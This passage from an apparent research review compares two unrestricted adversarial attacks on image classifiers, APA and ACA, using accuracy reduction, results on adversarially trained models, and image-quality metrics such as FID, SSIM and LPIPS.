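APA again had more attack success than ACA. The approximate version reduced accuracy by 10.6 points more than ACA did, and the exact version by 20.9 points more, close to the gains that Jiang and colleagues reported. APA also outperformed ACA on four adversarially trained classifiers, where average accuracy was 35.4% under ACA, 26.0% under the approximate version and 16.5% under the exact one.

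The advantage in picture quality did not appear in the FID scores. The approximate version scored slightly worse than ACA, and the exact version scored worst of all the unrestricted attacks compared. This doesn't directly contradict the SSIM and LPIPS results, because FID compares the statistics of whole sets of images rather than each picture with its own original. Each image can stay close to its original while the set shares some unnatural texture that shifts those statistics. But in Jiang and colleagues' results, the exact version scored better than the approximate one on both attack success and similarity, whereas by FID its stronger attack came with clearly worse pictures.

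Chen and colleagues didn't test a one-stage version of APA or vary the add-on. The best evidence on separating the objectives is therefore still the original comparison, in which the add-on and the order of optimisation changed together.
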